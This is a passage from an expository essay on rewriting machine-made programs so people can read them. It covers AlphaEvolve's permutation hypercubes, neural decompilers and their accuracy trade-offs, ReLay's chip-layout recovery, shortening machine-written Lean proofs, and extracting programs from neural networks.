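Both views can be right about different parts of the same result. In the choice experiments, the researchers could fully understand programs that kept at least three quarters of the improvement over hand-written models. The rest of the improvement seems real, since the more complex programs also predicted the choices of people and animals whose data the search hadn't used. It might consist of many small effects with no common idea behind them, leaving little to learn. It might also come from an idea that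 a shorter program could express, but that the search didn't find.

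## Can machine-made code be rewritten so that people can read it?

People have rewritten at least one machine-made program with complete success. AlphaEvolve wrote a program that did well on a problem about permutations, but the mathematicians who had set the problem didn't know why it worked. They needed several days to turn it into a rule they could explain and prove. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule and how they found it.

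### Hypercubes made of permutations

A permutation is an ordering of the numbers 0 to n − 1. The permutations form a network in which each point is a permutation, and two points are connected if swapping two numbers turns one ordering into the other. This network has 24 points for n = 4 and 3.6 million for n = 10. Some parts of it are hypercubes, which are cubes with any number of dimensions. A hypercube of dimension d has 2^d corners, one for each way to set d on/off switches, and an edge joins two corners when exactly one switch differs. Williamson, one of the five mathematicians, phrases the question as how large a hypercube the network contains.

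The group had already found permutations by hand that score 2n − 4 for even n and 2n − 5 for odd n. The score is quick to compute and equals the dimension when the permutations form a hypercube. They then tried FunSearch, which reached similar scores within half an hour. One of its programs contained a list that started at `n//3`, and a program from another run had `n//4` in the same place. The mathematicians tried other starting points and found that starting at 3 seemed to work best for every n. This edit gave 2n − 5 for all n, which was no better than the permutations they had found by hand.

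AlphaEvolve ran overnight, with a score that averaged over every n from 10 to 50, and its best program did much better. The program was long, and most of it did nothing useful. It contained a simulated annealing routine that almost never ran, and a search through a large family of constructions that always picked the same one. Once the mathematicians had found the part that did the work, they could describe what it produced when n is a power of two. In Python, their description for n = 2^m is:

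```python
def start(m):
    return [int(format(i, f"0{m}b")[::-1], 2) for i in range(2**m)]
```

The program's first permutation comes from writing each number in binary with m digits and reversing the digits. For n = 8, the number 3 is 011, which becomes 110, or 6. The whole list is 0, 4, 2, 6, 1, 5, 3, 7. The second permutation is the same list backwards, and the two lists are opposite corners of a hypercube.

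The case n = 4 shows why. The opposite corners are 0 2 1 3 and 3 1 2 0. The other corners are the remaining orders that have one of 0 and 1, and one of 2 and 3, in the first half. Four yes-or-no questions distinguish all 16 corners: whether the first number is smaller than the second, whether the third is smaller than the fourth, whether 0 comes before 1, and whether 2 comes before 3. Every answer is yes for 0 2 1 3 and no for 3 1 2 0. Swapping the first two numbers changes only the first answer, and swapping 0 and 1 changes only the third. The four answers therefore act as the coordinates of a four-dimensional hypercube.

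Larger powers of two need more questions, (n/2) × log₂ n in total. For n = 8 this gives 12, the same as the older construction, and for n = 1,024 it gives 5,120, compared with 2,044 for the older one. No hypercube can have a dimension above n × log₂ n, because the network doesn't have enough points, so the new ones have at least half the largest possible dimension.

The mathematicians saw from the scores alone that doubling n doubles the score and adds n. They learned the rule for the permutations from the code. They had already found the n = 8 pair by hand, but hadn't noticed its binary pattern. With the rule, they could work out what all the corners have in common and prove the result for every power of two. They also found that researchers in numerical integration already knew these permutations as a way to spread points evenly over a square.

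The researchers searched the run's logs and found that AlphaEvolve had written programs with the digit-reversal rule earlier. Those programs did very badly when n wasn't a power of two, so they had a low average score and left no descendants. The search later found the same idea again inside a longer program that was harder to read. The largest possible score never falls as n grows, so the scorer could have credited each n with the best result for any size up to n. The simple programs would then have ranked high.

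Ellenberg and colleagues suspect that this program's readability is connected to its working for every size and beating the old record by so much. By contrast, they still have no satisfying explanation for FunSearch's cap set of 512 vectors, and think there may be none. Even several days of expert work may therefore not uncover a simple rule, because the program may not contain one.

### From machine code back to C

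Williamson says that the group had to "decompile" the program. A compiler translates code in a language such as C into instructions for a processor, and discards the variable names, the comments and much of the structure. A decompiler tries to reverse this translation. Security analysts use decompilers to study malware and other programs whose source code they don't have.

Traditional decompilers such as Ghidra follow fixed rules and produce "pseudo-C", which is usually faithful but awkward. For a small made-up function, the result might be:

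```c
int FUN_00101149(int param_1)
{
  if (((param_1 & 3) == 0) && (param_1 % 100 != 0)) {
    return 1;
  }
  return 0;
}
```

The expression `param_1 & 3` is 0 exactly when the number is divisible by 4. Compilers often use such shortcuts because they are fast. A neural decompiler is a language model that takes the processor instructions or the pseudo-C and writes ordinary C. It might return this:

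```c
int is_leap_year(int year) {
    return (year % 4 == 0 && year % 100 != 0) || year % 400 == 0;
}
```

This is much easier to read, but it doesn't match the original, which has no rule for years divisible by 400 and so treats 2000 as an ordinary year. A model that has seen many correct leap-year functions could easily add the missing rule. An analyst investigating why some software failed on 29 February 2000 would then not see the bug in the rewritten code. *Decaf* (2026), which presents another neural decompiler, warns that such models offer no guarantees and are prone to writing code with a different meaning.

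Researchers therefore score the output in at least two ways. To test re-execution, they compile the recovered function, run it on test inputs and compare the results with the original's. To measure readability, they mostly use formulas or ratings by language models or people. In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods on 45,000 samples, made by compiling 500 C functions for nine processor types with different settings. Their readability score combines 31 features of the code and subtracts the pseudo-C's score, so a positive number means an improvement over the pseudo-C. The table shows five of the methods.

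| Method | Input | Compiles and can be called correctly | Passes the tests | Readability compared with pseudo-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | Pseudo-C | 64% | 58% | +0.05 |
| FidelityGPT | Pseudo-C | 47% | 35% | +0.42 |
| SK2Decompile | Pseudo-C | 53% | 33% | +0.33 |
| DeGPT | Pseudo-C | 30% | 25% | +0.31 |
| LLM4Decompile | Processor instructions | 14% | 5% | −0.47 |

The method that was most often correct was barely more readable than the pseudo-C, and the most readable one was correct about a third of the time. Agent4Decompile and FidelityGPT ran on the same language model, so the difference comes from how they use it. Agent4Decompile repeatedly compiles and runs its code, then repairs the errors. In an experiment by Kohli and colleagues, one round of compiler feedback raised the share of functions that passed by about a quarter but lowered the readability score by 18%, because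 the model added defensive code to make the function compile. When a second model role reviewed the code instead, both scores improved, by 9% and 14%, so correctness and readability don't always conflict.

Functions that run but give wrong results are the most dangerous for a reader. Among functions that compiled and could be called correctly, about 9% of those from Agent4Decompile failed the tests, compared with 26% for FidelityGPT and 38% for SK2Decompile.

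Results also depend heavily on the test set. *SK2Decompile* (2025) reports that about 70% of its functions passed on one set of programming exercises and 60% on another, roughly twice its rate in the comparison. The method recovers the structure of the code before it chooses names. This is a sensible way to limit the harm from bad names, since consistent renaming can't change what a function computes, but the names can still mislead readers, as LILO's did.

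### What users of decompilers say

Few researchers have tested readability with people. Of the 22 papers that Kohli and colleagues reviewed, nine measured readability in any way and three included user studies, which differed in their participants, questions and rating scales.

An older survey in *dewolf* (2022) showed each participant the output of one of three traditional decompilers for the same function. In most categories, the answers differed little between decompilers. Participants disagreed about basic style, such as how many variables the code should have, which suggests that no single formula will match everyone's taste.

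*The Incredible Shrinking Context... in a Decompiler Near You* (2024) asked eight specialists in the security of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, to judge the output of three decompilers. Each did three tasks and rated how strongly they agreed that the decompiler had expressed the logic accurately. Heimdall-rs did clearly worst because it often failed to recover the logic at all. Specialists can notice a failure that obvious, but they are less likely to catch the leap-year mistake, because the wrong function looks exactly as they would expect.

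### Recovering programs from chip layouts

ReLay, which learns a library from analog chip designs, first has to decompile them. Chu and colleagues give it a collection of generators, small programs that draw a transistor or another component from a few settings, and ReLay works out which generator and settings would have drawn each component in a design.

Suppose a generator draws a strip of width 2 between two strips of unknown width s, starting at an unknown position x. The strips' edges are at x, x + s, x + s + 2 and x + 2s + 2. If the edges in the layout are at 10, 13, 15 and 18, then x = 10 and s = 3 fit all four. If the last edge were at 19, no values would fit, and ReLay would rule this generator out.

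ReLay then chooses a set of generator calls that accounts for every component once. This produces a "flat" program, which reproduces the layout but is full of coordinates. ReLay makes the program more readable by adding loops and learned functions and by giving familiar groups of transistors their usual names, such as "current mirror". These steps shrink the typical program to 26% of its original size and reduce the count of numbers written in it from 1,180 to 124. Statements about which parts repeat or belong together replace most of the coordinates.

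Chu and colleagues tested ReLay on 133 layouts that they hadn't used in development. It recovered 107 of them, typically in about eight seconds. ReLay accepts a program only if the program's output matches the original file byte for byte. Apart from three software defects, every failure occurred because the layout contained something that no generator could draw. In those cases ReLay returned nothing, whereas a neural decompiler would normally return its best guess.

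### Shortening machine-written proofs

Proofs in Lean are also code, and the ones that machines write are often much longer than necessary. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) describes the intuition that they are large in an "unnatural" way, at least for people. This small made-up proof shows that if a is at most b, then a is at most b + 1:

```lean
theorem small (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) : a ≤ b + 1 := by
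  have h1 : 0 ≤ a := Nat.zero_le a
  have h2 : b ≤ b + 1 := Nat.le_succ b
  exact Nat.le_trans h h2
```

The line that proves `h1` is correct, but nothing uses `h1`. *AXLE* (2026) describes a tool that deletes unused steps like this one, repeats this until nothing changes, and undoes any deletion that causes an error. *NanoProof* (2026) does something similar to make its proofs more readable. In a typical run, it simplified 59% of the proofs that had more than one step.

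A language model can go further by looking for a different proof. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) trains one to do this and reports that proofs became shorter by an average of 87% on the MiniF2F problem set, 57% on the harder PutnamBench, and 49% on machine-written proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Some proofs would still be too long for people to read. An 87% cut to the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis would leave about 2.2 million lines.

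The shortest proof isn't always the clearest. The three lines above could be replaced by the single word `omega`, a Lean procedure that proves simple statements about whole numbers. Lean accepts this proof, but a reader no longer sees that the statement holds because a is at most b and b is at most b + 1. The version without `h1` is probably best for a student.

*A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) recommends choosing the command that does exactly what a person would say the step does. In its example, a line applied a library theorem as if to create a new fact, though it only restated an existing one. The improved version uses `rw`, short for "rewrite", which makes this clear to the reader. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) gives similar goals to an agent that tidies proofs. Its instructions are to use clear names, follow the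 conventions of Mathlib (Lean's main library of mathematics), and leave every theorem's statement unchanged.

### Turning neural networks into programs

Researchers have also tried to extract programs from neural networks, which are much further from readable code. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates Transformers, the type of network behind language models, into RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the steps a Transformer carries out. It reports that the result is often a short, readable program that behaves like the network. But the networks were small and trained on formal tasks that a short algorithm can solve. *Weights to Code* (2026) extracts human-readable programs from a modified network called the Discrete Transformer. Neither result shows that a large language model contains a program of readable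 length.

Another approach is to give a language model a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what the network does, and prompt the model to explain them. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), the model receives the weights only as text and can't run the network, so the task is more like reading a program than watching it run.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports a success with this method. Language models wrote the weights of networks that play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Two agents then had to translate the network written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra into Python without running it or simulating the game. Both found that nothing in the network depended on the bricks. This is hard to establish by watching the network play, since a player that returns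 every ball will break bricks whether or not it aims at them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which can't yet write a strong Breakout network itself, produced a translation that matched Astra's network in every game state.

This was possible because of the network's weights. Astra had set only 4% of them, with values up to 1,000. In the network trained with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, nearly all the weights were set, with a typical size of 0.08. Suppose a unit multiplies the distance between ball and paddle by its weight, then uses the standard logistic curve to convert the result to a value between 0 and 1. With a weight of 1,000, a distance of 1 gives almost exactly 1 and a distance of −1 almost exactly 0, so the unit works like an `if` statement. With a weight of 0.08, the outputs are 0.52 and 0.48, and the final decision depends on small contributions from many units. The experiment shows that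 a model can recover a program from a network that another model built like a program, but it is much weaker evidence about networks produced by ordinary training.

### Does the new code do the same thing?

Any of these rewrites might change what the code does. Rice's theorem rules out a method that can always tell whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers use partial checks or none. Of the 18 neural decompilation methods that Kohli and colleagues reviewed, 12 work in a single pass instead of repeatedly testing and repairing their output.

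Tests are the usual check, but they can miss rare differences, just as they can miss a rule left out of a world model. The two leap-year functions, for example, disagree on only one year between 1901 and 2099.

Sometimes people can test every case that matters. Both functions depend only on the remainder after dividing the year by 400, so 400 tests are enough to compare them for all years. Someone has to notice this and write a small proof of it. The Breakout comparison is also complete, because it covers every game state and there are a limited number of them.

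A stricter check is to recompile the decompiled code with the same compiler and settings and compare the instructions with the original. If every byte matches, the two programs do the same thing. But equivalent programs often compile to different instructions, so this check rejects many correct answers. Of Agent4Decompile's functions, 58% passed the tests and 22% matched exactly. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) describes Decompetition, which uses an exact match to tell people when they have finished decompiling a program by hand. It also describes FoxDec, which uses the proof assistant Isabelle to verify part of its work and whose designers put correctness ahead of readability.

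ReLay's byte-for-byte check is just as strict, but it covers only the original layout. It doesn't show whether the recovered program draws sensible layouts when a designer changes its settings. Chu and colleagues tested this separately by changing one line in each of 245 programs to produce layouts for other manufacturing processes. Most of the new layouts passed the standard checks, and most failures involved components such as resistors, which are drawn differently for each process.

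Proofs are the easiest machine-made code to rewrite safely. Rewriting a program can change what it returns, but any valid proof of a theorem establishes the same result. If the theorem's statement hasn't changed and Lean accepts the new proof, the rewrite is correct, however different the steps are.

The mathematicians who studied the hypercubes didn't need their rule to match AlphaEvolve's program. The rule covers only powers of two, while the program also handles the sizes in between. They proved directly that the rule produces large hypercubes, so any differences from the program didn't matter. A security analyst does need the rewritten code to match the original, because the analyst has to know what the original program does, including its mistakes. The version of the leap-year function with the extra rule is better code, but it no longer contains the bug that the analyst was looking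 for.
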